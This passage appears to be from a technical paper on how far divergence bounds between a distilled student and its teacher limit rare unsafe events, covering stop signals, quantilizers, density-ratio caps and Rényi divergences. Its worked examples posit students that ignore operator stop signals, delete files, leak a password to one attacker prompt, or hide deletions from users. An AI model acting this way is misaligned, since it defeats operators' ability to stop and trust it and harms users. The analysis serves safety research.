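The inequality also requires every step to count equally, but many algorithms multiply later costs by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99 per step, an accident certain to happen at step 500 contributes less than 0.007 to the expected cost.

### Safety and liveness

"Safety property" has a narrower meaning in computer science than in everyday speech. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeating forever if the program stops. They define a property as a set of runs. It is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the property. "Never deletes a file" is a safety property because once a run includes a deletion, nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

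A property is a liveness property if every finite history can be extended to satisfy it. "Eventually asks for confirmation" is an example, since an assistant that has not asked for a thousand steps might ask at the next one.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Ask for confirmation, and delete nothing until then" combines the safety property "delete nothing before asking" with the liveness property "ask at some point". The student that always archives satisfies the safety property in every run but never satisfies the liveness property, because it never asks. Reverse KL penalises the loss of a behaviour like this only lightly.

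Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If the assistant must ask within 20 steps, then 20 steps without a question violate the property. Any run with a fixed maximum length has a built-in deadline, so the distinction matters mainly for agents that run indefinitely. A long enough test of such an agent could catch it deleting a file, but no test could show that it will never hand back control.

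Once δ is above zero, a single run can't refute Q(B) ≤ δ either, because one deletion may be among those the limit permits. *Probably Safe or Live* (Katoen, Song and Zhang, 2014) extends the distinction to random systems by replacing the single run with a tree of all possible runs and their probabilities. Suppose the limit on the probability of deletion is one half. If the true probability is higher, the excess is already visible at some finite depth of the tree, so "at most one half" is a safety property.

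If a rule requires the probability of a deletion to be below one half, a student can violate it without the violation showing at any finite depth. Suppose the student's first deletion comes at step one with probability 1/4, at step two with probability 1/8, and so on, halving each time. The total is exactly one half, which violates the rule, but the total up to any finite step is below one half. This is a technical reason to write the limit with ≤, because a total above one half must already exceed one half at some finite step.

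### A stop signal that rarely arrives

Many safety rules apply only after a trigger. If an operator sends a stop signal, the agent should stop. What matters is then a conditional probability:

Q(disobeys | signal) = Q(signal and disobeys) / Q(signal)

The numerator is the probability of an event, so an upper bound on it has the standard form. But when the signal is rare, the numerator is tiny even if the student nearly always disobeys.

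Suppose the signal arrives in 1 run in 10,000 and the teacher always obeys it. The student matches the teacher in every other respect but disobeys 99% of the time when it receives the signal. Runs without the signal add nothing to the forward KL. A signalled run adds ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 nats, because the student gives only a 1% chance to what the teacher always does. The average over all runs is

0.0001 × ln(1/0.01) ≈ 0.00046 nats

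The disk student that deletes files one time in ten has a forward KL more than 200 times as large as this student's. Total variation for this student is only 0.000099, so it is also a poor warning sign. Reverse KL is infinite if the teacher's probability of disobeying is exactly zero. If the teacher disobeys one signal in a million, reverse KL is about 0.0014 nats, because it too is multiplied by the frequency of the signal.

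This student would comfortably satisfy a limit of one disobedient run in a thousand. A designer would have to set δ at one in a million to hold disobedience to 1% of signals. A test of 1,000 ordinary runs would probably also miss the fault.

The frequency of stop signals may also change after deployment. Operators send them when something looks wrong, so a student that makes more mistakes than its teacher will receive more stop signals. If the frequency rose to 1 run in 100, this student would disobey an operator in about 1 run in 100.

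The designers can close this gap by sending the signal to the teacher many times, recording what it does and adding those runs to the training data. If the signal occurs in a share r of the training runs, the student's disobedience adds r × ln(1/0.01) to the loss. The last column below gives the highest rate of disobedience compatible with a total forward KL of 0.01 nats on the training runs, which is 1 − exp(−0.01/r).

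| Share of training runs with a signal | Forward KL from 99% disobedience | Highest disobedience at a forward KL of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00046 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.046 | 63% |
| 1 in 2 | 2.3 | 2% |

Changing the mix this way does not change the teacher's response to any given history, so a student that can copy the teacher exactly has the same optimum as before. A small student will fit histories that contain a signal more closely, at the expense of others. The change covers signals like those in the training data. If the designers sent them at random during uneventful runs, the student has had little practice at stopping during an incident, when operators are most likely to want it to stop.

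### Rules about every possible input

The designers could add more stop signals because they knew what a stop signal looked like, but a rule such as "no prompt makes the assistant reveal the password" also covers prompts that nobody has thought of. For each prompt x, revealing the password is an event B with probability Q(B | x). The rule limits the largest of these probabilities over all x, whereas training minimises the average loss over the prompts in the data.

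Suppose a student reveals the password whenever it receives one particular prompt, which makes up a millionth of ordinary traffic. Its average failure rate is one in a million, but an attacker who finds the prompt succeeds every time. Nobody can search for such prompts exhaustively, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 different prompts of 100 tokens.

*PACE* (2026) describes the same difficulty for agents that use external tools. A tool's description produces a different distribution over trajectories in each context where the model reads it. No audit of the tool can list all these contexts, and an attacker may write part of the context and change it after each failed attempt.

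A rule about every input can still hold if something enforces it for all inputs. For example, a filter can remove the password from any output, whatever the prompt, although it would miss the password spelled backwards. This guarantee doesn't depend on the divergence between student and teacher.

### Costs with no maximum

The formula for expected cost above requires the cost to have a maximum, C. Without one, a tiny change in probabilities can change the average by any amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed quantities, meaning those whose probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. If the teacher's cost is heavy-tailed, a student can have an arbitrarily high average cost and an arbitrarily small reverse KL.

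Suppose the teacher's cost exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x of at least 1. Its average cost is 2, and its cost exceeds one million once in a trillion runs. Now suppose a student exceeds one million once in ten thousand runs, but matches the teacher's distribution of costs within the runs above one million and within the rest. Its average cost is about 202, but its reverse KL is only 0.0017 nats. If the student instead raises the probability of a cost above one billion to one in ten million, the average is again about 202, and the reverse KL is only 0.0000024 nats. The average stays the same because the extreme costs are a thousand times larger and a thousand times less likely, while the divergence falls roughly in proportion to their probability.

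Kwa and colleagues also prove that this can't happen when the teacher's cost is light-tailed. A limit on reverse KL then limits the student's average cost, which approaches the teacher's as the divergence approaches zero. They were studying errors in the reward models used to train language models, where developers penalise divergence from a starting model. The rewards they measured from two open-source reward models looked consistent with light tails. This is somewhat reassuring about those models, but not about financial or physical losses, which can have much heavier tails.

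Forward KL gives no such protection, even when the teacher's costs are small. Suppose the teacher's cost never exceeds 1, and the student incurs a cost of one billion in one run in a thousand but otherwise matches the teacher. The student's average cost is about a million, and its forward KL is ln(1/0.999) ≈ 0.001 nats. The forward KL would be the same if the cost were a trillion. Reverse KL would be infinite in both cases, provided the teacher's probability of such a run is exactly zero.

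One remedy is to limit the probability that the loss exceeds a stated level, which is an ordinary bad event. Another is to cap the loss, though with a cap of one billion the average can still change greatly.

### Comparisons between runs

Some requirements concern how runs relate to each other. Non-interference, the standard example from computer security, requires that nothing privileged users do affects what ordinary users see. No single run can show a violation, because that depends on what ordinary users would have seen if privileged users had acted differently.

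*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes such requirements as hyperproperties. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, where each system is the set of all the runs it can produce, whereas an ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) gives information flow, knowledge and robustness as examples.

One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is directly relevant to mode-seeking students. A program outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily among the three, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. We can then remove runs until the program always outputs the secret. Every remaining run was acceptable before, so the new program satisfies every ordinary property that the old one did, but anyone who sees its output learns the secret.

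A student that drops part of its teacher's behaviour can do the same. If the teacher chooses each of the three options with equal probability, it outputs the true value of the secret two-thirds of the time. A student that always outputs the true value has a reverse KL of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 nats, and checking single outputs would not reveal a problem.

That teacher already leaks some information, since its outputs favour the true value. Clarkson and Schneider's probabilistic version of non-interference is stricter and requires that the probabilities of what the observer sees don't depend on the secret. If a teacher meets this standard and the student is within a total variation distance of 0.01 from it for each value of the secret, the student's output probabilities can differ between two values by at most 0.02. This bound requires the student to be close to the teacher for every value, and a rare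 value raises the same problem as a rare stop signal.

Similar requirements arise for language-model agents. *AgentSecBench* (2026) tests whether changing a protected input can affect an observable output. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) finds that several authorisation rules for agents are safety properties of single runs, but that a rule about purpose is not. For example, a scheduling assistant that may read patients' diagnoses only to judge urgency might offer later appointments to people with a stigmatised illness. The diagnosis would never appear in its output, so software that tracks private data would miss the violation. Detecting it requires comparing two requests that differ only in the diagnosis.

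A requirement can carry over from teacher to student even if it is a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider classify "the mean response time over all runs is at most one second" as a hyperproperty, since one slow run does not violate it. But if response times have a maximum, this requirement limits the average of a bounded quantity, like the one discussed above. The useful test is whether the requirement concerns the average of a bounded number that can be computed from each run separately.

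Computing the number may take more than simple logic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, describes a tool that turns a conversation's messages into true-or-false statements and checks rules about their order. The survey notes that this kind of logic cannot express a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window. Such a limit still defines an event, because a program can calculate the rate from the record of a run.

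### Reasons, goals and internal representations

Two networks can assign the same probability to every trajectory but compute those probabilities differently. Both KL divergences between them are then zero, and nothing calculated from their trajectories can distinguish them. Therefore, a requirement that the student share the teacher's goals, or stop for the same reason as the teacher, cannot be stated in terms of the probabilities of events in a trajectory.

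Suppose one student has learned a general tendency to defer to operators, and another has learned to stop when it meets one particular phrase. They behave identically as long as operators use that phrase. The difference matters in practice only if they would act differently after some history, such as one in which an operator rewords the instruction. Training may never have included such a history. Much of the practical concern about goals is therefore about rare triggers and untried inputs, where a small average divergence gives little assurance about how the student will behave.

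When a model writes out its reasoning, some of that reasoning becomes part of the trajectory. A proposal to avoid oversight in the written reasoning is therefore an event, and a safety property can limit its probability like that of any other event. However, the text alone can't show whether it describes the computation that produced the answer.

### Enlarging the trajectory

One could object that all these exclusions come from defining the trajectory too narrowly. If the trajectory also included the prompt, the trigger and an auditor's verdict, many more properties would be events.

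The objection is right about anything that depends on the run in the same way for both policies. Let z be an addition to the record, drawn with probability A(z | trajectory) whichever policy produced the trajectory. The factor A then cancels from the ratio of student to teacher, just as the environment's factors do, and

KL(P with z || Q with z) = KL(P||Q)

The same holds for reverse KL. The addition might be a hidden fault in the environment, a consequence that appears a week later, or the verdict of a person who reads the transcript. Events can be defined using any of these without increasing the divergence.

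An auditor can make mistakes, so a limit on how often it flags runs doesn't by itself limit how often runs are bad. If the auditor flags 90% of bad runs, and at most 0.09% of all runs are both bad and flagged, then at most 0.1% of runs are bad. But the 90% rate has to hold for the student's bad runs, and a teacher that almost never misbehaves provides few examples for checking it.

Comparisons between runs can sometimes be treated as events too. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if k runs are always enough to exhibit a violation of a hyperproperty, the rule becomes an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. For example, if a password is split into five parts and the student reveals a different part in each of five runs, only the combined record gives the password away. The KL divergence for five independent runs is five times that of one run, so the same closeness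 to the teacher on each run gives a weaker guarantee. No fixed number of copies is enough for the rule "never reveal all the parts, however many there are".

Recording more about each trajectory does not make a rare trigger more common. When the record includes whether the stop signal arrived, the forward KL of the disobedient student is still 0.00046 nats. Changing how often the signal occurred in training repaired the student. Recording the prompt defines a separate event for each prompt but provides no way to check them all. Recording the size of each loss leaves the average loss as unstable as before.

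The objection fails altogether for an audit that looks inside the network, because the verdict then depends on which network is running as well as on what it did. The forward KL of the enlarged record becomes

KL(P||Q) + the average, over teacher trajectories, of the KL between the two verdict distributions

Distillation on actions lowers the first term but does not optimize the second. If a probe of internal activations always raises an alarm on the student and never on the teacher, the second term is infinite even when the two policies behave identically. Someone would have to run the probe on the student to detect this, and would also need evidence that an alarm means the same thing in both networks.

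## How far KL and total variation bounds limit a bad event

Suppose the teacher causes a bad event B once in a million runs, and a developer wants to use the measured divergence between student and teacher to bound how often the student could cause B. This requires the divergence between whole runs. KL adds up over steps, so the KL for a whole run is usually much larger than the per-token loss that training software reports.

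### Total variation

By the definition of total variation, for every event B

|Q(B) − P(B)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

Similarly, the average of a cost between 0 and C can shift by at most C times the total variation. This is because the average is the sum of the probabilities that the cost exceeds each level, and each of those probabilities can shift by at most the total variation. If the cost is the number of files deleted, capped at ten, and the total variation is 0.10, the average can rise by at most one file. A student reaches this limit if it deletes ten files in a tenth of all runs, and the teacher would have deleted none in those runs.

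The total variation bound covers every event, so nobody has to specify the bad ones in advance. But under this bound, the student's probability can exceed the teacher's by the same fixed amount, however small the teacher's probability is. With a total variation of 0.01, an event that happens once in a million of the teacher's runs could happen in slightly over 1% of the student's, which is about ten thousand times as often. The bound guarantees that the event's probability at most doubles only if the total variation is at most one in a million.

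### Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber

Training usually yields a KL divergence, which two standard inequalities convert into a limit on total variation:

- Pinsker: TV ≤ √(KL/2)
- Bretagnolle–Huber: TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))

Either KL divergence can go into these formulas, and the smaller one gives the tighter limit. For the disk student that deletes one time in ten, forward KL is 0.105 nats. Pinsker limits total variation to 0.23 and Bretagnolle–Huber limits it to 0.32, while the true value is 0.10. For the student that always archives, reverse KL is 0.511 nats. Pinsker gives 0.51 and Bretagnolle–Huber gives 0.63, while the true value is 0.40.

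When the KL divergence exceeds 2 nats, Pinsker's bound on total variation exceeds 1 and is useless, as Canonne (2022) points out in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays below 1 for every finite KL divergence and is never more than √2 times Pinsker's. It becomes tighter than Pinsker's at about 1.6 nats, according to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024).

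Divergences that large arise easily when someone compares many runs at once, because the KL divergence for n independent runs is n times that of one run. Canonne uses the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality to work out how many tosses it takes to tell a biased coin from a fair one, and the same argument applies to an auditor telling a student from its teacher. For the auditor's test to be wrong at most 0.1% of the time about either policy, the two sets of runs must have a total variation of at least 0.998. For the student that deletes one time in ten, Pinsker implies only that reaching that total variation takes at least 19 runs. Bretagnolle–Huber implies at least 53, and the true number is 59.

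### Merging trajectories into two outcomes

Neither inequality takes into account that the teacher rarely causes the event. One can get a sharper limit by ignoring everything about a trajectory except whether B occurred. Write p for P(B) and q for Q(B). On a trajectory in B, the log ratio of teacher to student splits into two parts:

ln [P(trajectory) / Q(trajectory)] = ln(p/q) + ln [P(trajectory | B) / Q(trajectory | B)]

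The same split works outside B, with 1 − p and 1 − q. Averaging over the teacher's runs gives

KL(P||Q) = kl(p||q) + p × (KL within B) + (1 − p) × (KL outside B)

where kl is the divergence between the two-outcome distributions:

kl(p||q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The other two terms can't be negative, so kl(p||q) ≤ KL(P||Q); that is, merging all trajectories into "B" and "not B" cannot increase the divergence. The same argument with P and Q exchanged gives kl(q||p) ≤ KL(Q||P).

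The two sides of the inequality are equal when the student has the same conditional distributions as the teacher, both given B and given not B. So for any q the inequality allows, there is a possible student that produces B with probability q and stays within the stated KL. A tighter limit requires information about the student besides its divergence from the teacher.

Canonne's proof of Pinsker's inequality starts from the same merging step, and it shows why that inequality is so weak for rare events. When q is larger than p,

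kl(p||q) = ∫ (x − p) / [x(1 − x)] dx, for x from p to q

The proof replaces x(1 − x) with its maximum, 1/4, which leaves 2(q − p)². This loses little when the probabilities are near one half, but when x is about 0.001, x(1 − x) is about 250 times smaller than 1/4, so the replacement discards nearly all of the integrand.

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) reduces both the Pinsker and Bretagnolle–Huber inequalities to the two-outcome case. No formula gives q from p and the KL divergence, but a computer can solve for q numerically. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, recommends doing this when the tightest limit matters, and shows that the result is much tighter than Pinsker's when the probability is small.

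### What each direction allows

If the teacher never causes B, then p = 0 and the two-outcome forward KL is ln[1/(1 − q)]. A forward KL of ε nats therefore allows

Q(B) ≤ 1 − exp(−ε)

The disk student that deletes one time in ten is at this limit, since 1 − exp(−0.105) = 0.10. If the teacher never causes B, reverse KL is infinite unless q is also zero, so any finite reverse KL, even 50 nats, guarantees that the student never causes B.

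Much of this advantage disappears once the teacher's probability of B is above zero, as it always is for an unfiltered language model. The following table gives the highest probability of B under the student at each divergence, assuming that the teacher causes B once in a million runs.

| KL for the whole run (nats) | Pinsker, either direction | Two outcomes, forward KL | Two outcomes, reverse KL |
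|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.2% | 0.10% | 0.023% |
| 0.01 | 7.1% | 1.0% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 71% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10 | no limit | over 99.99% | 76% |

Even at 0.01 nats, the event could be about 10,000 times as likely under the student as under the teacher if that is the forward KL, and about 1,600 times as likely if it is the reverse KL. A divergence of 0.01 nats at each of a thousand tokens would add up to 10 nats, which would put the student in the last row.

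Reverse KL does better by a factor of about six at 0.01 nats, but making the teacher safer widens that lead very slowly. For small q, the two-outcome reverse KL is roughly

q × [ln(q/p) − 1]

and p appears only inside the logarithm. At a reverse KL of 0.01 nats, the student can cause B in 0.16% of runs if the teacher's probability is one in a million, 0.079% if it is one in a billion, and 0.052% if it is one in a trillion. Making the teacher a million times safer improves the guarantee about the student by a factor of three. Even a student that causes B in every single run has a reverse KL of no more than about 13.8 nats from the one-in-a-million teacher, if it otherwise behaves as the teacher does in the runs where B occurs.

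A bound on KL in either direction guarantees that a rare catastrophe stays rare only if the bound is about as small as the catastrophe's probability. To ensure that B is at most ten times as likely under the student as under the teacher, a developer would need a forward KL below 0.0000067 nats or a reverse KL below 0.000014 nats over the whole run.

Confirming such a figure from sampled runs is about as hard as measuring the event directly. Suppose the student causes B once in 100,000 runs and otherwise matches the teacher. Its log ratio is large only in those rare runs, so the developer needs hundreds of thousands of runs to include any of them in an estimate of reverse KL, and could count the bad events in the same runs. Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary at every step helps if a single token decides whether B occurs, because the calculation then includes the student's excess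 probability on that token even if no run samples it.

These limits describe the worst student compatible with a given divergence. Students may plausibly do better than the table, since training doesn't search for the worst one and a real student probably spreads its divergence over thousands of harmless differences in wording. But this is a claim about how networks generalize, and it needs evidence beyond the KL figure, because a student that varies its wording can have the same KL as one that sometimes deletes files.

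### Density-ratio caps

A different kind of guarantee limits the ratio of the two policies' probabilities on every trajectory:

Q(trajectory) ≤ M × P(trajectory)

Adding this up over the trajectories in B gives Q(B) ≤ M × P(B). If M is 10, an event that happens once in a million runs under the teacher happens at most once in 100,000 runs under the student. An event that never happens under the teacher also never happens under the student. For a fixed M, making an event ten times rarer under the teacher makes the student's upper bound ten times smaller.

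A cap also gives several guarantees that a small KL divergence doesn't. It limits the student's average for any nonnegative cost, even an unbounded one, to M times the teacher's average. It also covers rare triggers. If the environment sends a stop signal with the same probability whatever the agent does, that probability cancels from the ratio, so the student disobeys signals at most M times as often as the teacher. If the teacher disobeys one signal in a million and the student disobeys 99% of them, the ratio on the disobedient runs is 990,000, although the reverse KL is only about 0.0014 nats. By the same reasoning, a cap holds separately for each prompt with positive probability.

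A cap of M limits reverse KL to ln M, because reverse KL is an average log ratio. The steering student that copies one side of the road satisfies a cap of 2. But a limit on reverse KL doesn't imply a cap of similar size. The disk student that deletes one time in ten has a reverse KL of only about 1.06 nats from a teacher that deletes one time in a million, but its ratio on deletion is 100,000.

A cap on the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's is hard to establish because it must hold for every trajectory, whereas training minimises an average and a sample of runs shows only the ratios on those runs. Caps also multiply over steps. If the student is never more than 1% likelier than the teacher to choose any token, the cap for a 1,000-token response is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. The Preserving Unlikeliness theorem, a result about Bayesian imitators, is another attempt to carry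 a teacher's small probabilities over to its student.

### Quantilizers

The best-known use of density-ratio caps in AI alignment is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 as a safer alternative to an agent that always picks the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as those people would take, and ranks the actions by a utility function. It then picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution.

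Suppose a person who wants more disk space archives old files 70% of the time, compresses them 25% of the time, moves them to a server just under 5% of the time, and deletes everything one time in a million. If utility is the amount of space freed, deletion ranks first and moving files ranks second. A maximizer would always delete everything. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 would sample from the top 5% of the person's behaviour, which consists of deleting everything and moving files. It would delete everything one time in 50,000.

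That is 20 times the person's rate, and 20 is 1/q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that a quantilizer makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the cap M is 1/q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, states the result in terms of expected cost, which is at most 10 times as high for a 0.1-quantilizer as for the base distribution.

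Taylor also showed that nothing weaker than a cap gives this protection. Suppose all we know about some hidden cost is that it averages at most k under the base distribution D. The cost might fall entirely on one action a, where it would equal k/D(a). A strategy S that takes this action with probability S(a) would then have an average cost of

k × S(a) / D(a)

So the worst-case average loss is k times the largest ratio of S to D. *When to use quantilization*, an online post, describes this as an adversary placing all the loss on whichever action the strategy has made much more likely. Among strategies that stay within a given cap, a quantilizer has the highest expected utility.

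According to the same post, agents that maximise a mixture of utility and similarity to demonstrations usually settle on one fixed action, so their hidden costs can be unlimited. With a reverse-KL penalty, by contrast, the best policy remains random. If training maximises expected reward minus β times reverse KL, the optimal policy multiplies each action's base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no action can become more than exp(1/β) times as likely, which is about 22,000 times for β = 0.1. If the reward has no upper limit, there may be no cap on this increase.

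Quantilizers have the same weakness as other caps when decisions repeat. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers perform poorly in repeated games. Suppose a catastrophe requires six independent choices, and a person would make each one time in ten. The person would then cause the catastrophe one time in a million. A 0.1-quantilizer that decides each step separately could cause it every time, if each of those choices ranked in the top tenth by expected utility. MIRI adds that results depend strongly on the base distribution, and that trouble arises when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

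Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a robot hop, and playing video pinball. In each, the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. For example, a reinforcement learner could score highly at pinball by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learners on the designer's measure in all three tasks. Imitating only the top 1% of demonstrations helped substantially in the hopping task compared with plain imitation. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, even though pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

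Carey advises caution partly because the quantilizers in these experiments were neural networks that learned by imitating the selected demonstrations. The cap holds for the distribution they were imitating, but a network, like a distilled student, only approximates its target. If the network learns by maximum likelihood, training controls forward KL, and a forward KL of 0.01 nats again allows a forbidden action in 1% of runs. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, a proponent of risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

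### Enforcing a cap when the policy runs

A cap is easier to enforce while generating outputs than to train into a network. If a program draws ten responses from the teacher and keeps one by any rule, no response becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the teacher, because it had to be among the ten.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, extend this approach to a group of models, some of which may be malicious. The user states how many of the k models, s, are to count as safe, without having to say which. In each round, the program takes these steps:

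1. It draws a response from one of the models, chosen at random.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k models gives to this response.
3. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers, divided by the average of all k.

The program abstains after R rejections. The chance that a given round returns a particular response is exactly the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it. Over R rounds, the chance of returning that response is at most R times this average. For any set of unsafe responses, the program's risk is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This bound doesn't require anyone to define "unsafe" or recognise an unsafe response.

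This would also work with a student and its teacher, setting s to 1. Each round then returns an answer with probability equal to the smaller of the two models' probabilities, summed over all responses, which is one minus the total variation. For the disk student that deletes one time in ten, that probability is 0.9. With R = 2, the program abstains 1% of the time and deletes files at most twice as often as the teacher, or two times in a million.

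The method works only when the models' output distributions overlap, and on long responses they often don't. Two good models may phrase the same answer differently, and each may give the other's wording a tiny probability. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation and suggest that developers may have to restructure their systems to increase the overlap. With a student and its teacher, the method also requires running the teacher, which distillation is largely meant to avoid.

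### Rényi divergences

Between reverse KL, which averages the log ratio, and a cap, which limits its maximum, there is a family of measures called Rényi divergences. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) defines the divergence of order α, with the student's distribution first, as

D_α(Q||P) = [1/(α − 1)] × ln Σ Q(trajectory)^α × P(trajectory)^(1 − α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes reverse KL. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio of Q to P, so limiting it is the same as imposing a cap. Higher orders give more weight to trajectories that the student has made much more likely. Merging trajectories into two outcomes cannot increase any of these divergences, and for orders above 1 this gives

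Q(B) ≤ [exp(D_α) × P(B)]^((α − 1)/α)

At order 2, the student's limit falls with the square root of the teacher's probability, so making the teacher a million times safer improves the guarantee by a factor of a thousand, where reverse KL at 0.01 nats gave a factor of three. Solving the two-outcome case exactly gives somewhat tighter numbers. If the teacher causes B in one run per million, the student can cause it in at most this many:

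| Order of the divergence | At 0.01 nats | At 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reverse KL) | 1,570 | 95,100 |
| 2 | 101 | 1,310 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 9.8 |
| Infinity (density-ratio cap) | 1.01 | 2.7 |

A limit of a given number of nats is harder to meet at a higher order, because the divergence never decreases as the order rises. In the disk example, where the student deletes one time in ten and the teacher one time in a million, the divergence is 1.06 nats at order 1, 9.2 at order 2, 11.3 at order 10 and 11.5 at infinity. Order 2 is already enough to show how much the student differs from its teacher.

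Researchers who study rare events use these divergences for the same reason. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) bounds how much a rare event's probability changes when a model's parameters change. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) uses the same family but divides each divergence by its order, so its values are not directly comparable with those above.

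High orders are hard to estimate from samples. The order 2 estimate averages Q/P over the student's runs, and this ratio can be 100,000 for a single forbidden run but is about 1 for an ordinary run. The estimate therefore looks reassuringly low until the sample includes a forbidden run. Raising the order brings the guarantee closer to a cap but makes it depend more on runs that have not been sampled.

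### Required events

A safeguard can fail by disappearing. Suppose the teacher asks for confirmation in 5% of its runs, and the student never asks but otherwise behaves as the teacher does in the other 95%. Like the disk student that always archives, it has an infinite forward KL. Its reverse KL is only

ln(1/0.95) ≈ 0.051 nats

The two-outcome calculation gives the lowest probability of asking that each divergence allows:

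| KL for the whole run (nats) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 1.0% | 0.29% |
| 0.1 | 0.27% | 0 |
| 1 | 4 in 100 billion | 0 |

If the forward KL divergence is finite, the student has some chance of doing anything the teacher sometimes does. A finite reverse KL means the student never does anything the teacher never does. Swapping the teacher and student policies in either limit gives the other.

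Both kinds of protection weaken in the same way when the probabilities are small but not zero. At a forward KL of 1 nat, the student can ask as rarely as four times in 100 billion runs, which is too rare to be a safeguard. At 0.01 nats, well below the teacher's 5% probability of asking, forward and reverse KL protect the question almost equally well.

Whether a designer describes an event as bad or required matters less than how often it happens under the teacher. If the teacher asks a required question in every run, any finite reverse KL guarantees that the student always asks it too. A forward KL of ε would allow the student to skip the question in up to 1 − exp(−ε) of its runs.

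The same distinction applies to a safeguard that the teacher uses only when it is needed. The 0.051 nats above assumes that asking was optional, so a student could skip it and do something else the teacher also does. If instead a user requests deletion in 5% of runs and the teacher always asks before doing anything else, a student that deletes the files straight away does something the teacher never does, and its reverse KL is infinite. So reverse KL is weakest on precautions that a teacher takes only some of the time in the same situation, such as spot checks and occasional requests for a second opinion.

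Density-ratio caps are also one-sided, since they limit how much more likely the student can make a run but not how much less likely. The student that never asks is at most 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 times as likely as its teacher to produce any run, so it satisfies nearly any cap a developer would choose. Carey finds a corresponding gap in the theory of quantilizers, whose guarantee assumes an upper limit on an action's hidden value. Without upper or lower limits on hidden value, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee, because any other strategy might make some very valuable action less frequent.

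A cap in the opposite direction, P(trajectory) ≤ M × Q(trajectory), would close this gap, because the student would then do everything at least 1/M times as often as the teacher. The disk teacher deletes once in a million runs and asks in 40% of them. With M = 2 in both directions, its student would delete at most twice in a million runs and ask in at least 20%.

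## From per-step loss to a guarantee over a whole trajectory

The limits on bad events apply to whole trajectories, but the per-step losses from training add up to a whole-trajectory KL divergence only if they are measured on histories drawn from the right distribution.

### The chain rule

Write T for the number of steps in a run and h_t for the history before step t. Once the environment's probabilities cancel, the ratio of P to Q is a product over the two policies' choices, which the logarithm turns into a sum:

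ln [P(trajectory) / Q(trajectory)] = Σ ln [P(a_t | h_t) / Q(a_t | h_t)], for t from 1 to T

Averaged over the teacher's runs, the left side is the forward KL between whole runs. For each term on the right, hold the history fixed and average over the teacher's next action, which gives the forward KL at that history. Then average over the histories that the teacher reaches at step t:

KL(P||Q) = Σ E_P[KL(P(· | h_t) || Q(· | h_t))]

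Here E_P averages over the teacher's histories. Turning the ratio upside down and averaging over the student's runs gives the other direction:

KL(Q||P) = Σ E_Q[KL(Q(· | h_t) || P(· | h_t))]

*Foundation Models for Decision Making* (Yang, Nachum et al., 2023) describes the goal of imitation learning as keeping a divergence between whole trajectories small, such as KL(P||Q). It describes behaviour cloning, the simplest method, as supervised learning of the teacher's action at each recorded history. With the log loss, this is maximum likelihood, so by the chain rule it minimises KL(P||Q) over whole trajectories.

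If the KL at every history is at most ε, the KL over a run of T steps is at most Tε. *Trust-Region Behavior Blending for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses this bound to limit how far the policy that generates the training text can differ from the student.

Many programs report an average per token instead of a sum. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, divide each response's divergence by its length. If every response has the same length, multiplying by that length recovers the sum. Piskorz and colleagues point out that when lengths vary, the averaged loss is generally not a constant multiple of the whole-run KL. Suppose half of all responses have 10 tokens, half have 10,000, and the reported average is 0.001 nats. The whole-run KL is then 0.01 nats if all the divergence is in the short responses and 10 nats if it is all in the long ones.

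### Forward KL on student histories, reverse KL on teacher histories

Give the disk assistant a second step, in which it reports to the user on what it did. The teacher deletes the files one time in a million, and after a deletion it conceals the fact one time in a million. The student deletes one time in ten and then conceals the deletion half the time. Both report truthfully after archiving or asking. The per-step divergences, summed over the two steps, are:

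| | Teacher's histories | Student's histories |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.105 | 0.175 |
| Reverse KL | 1.06 | 1.68 |

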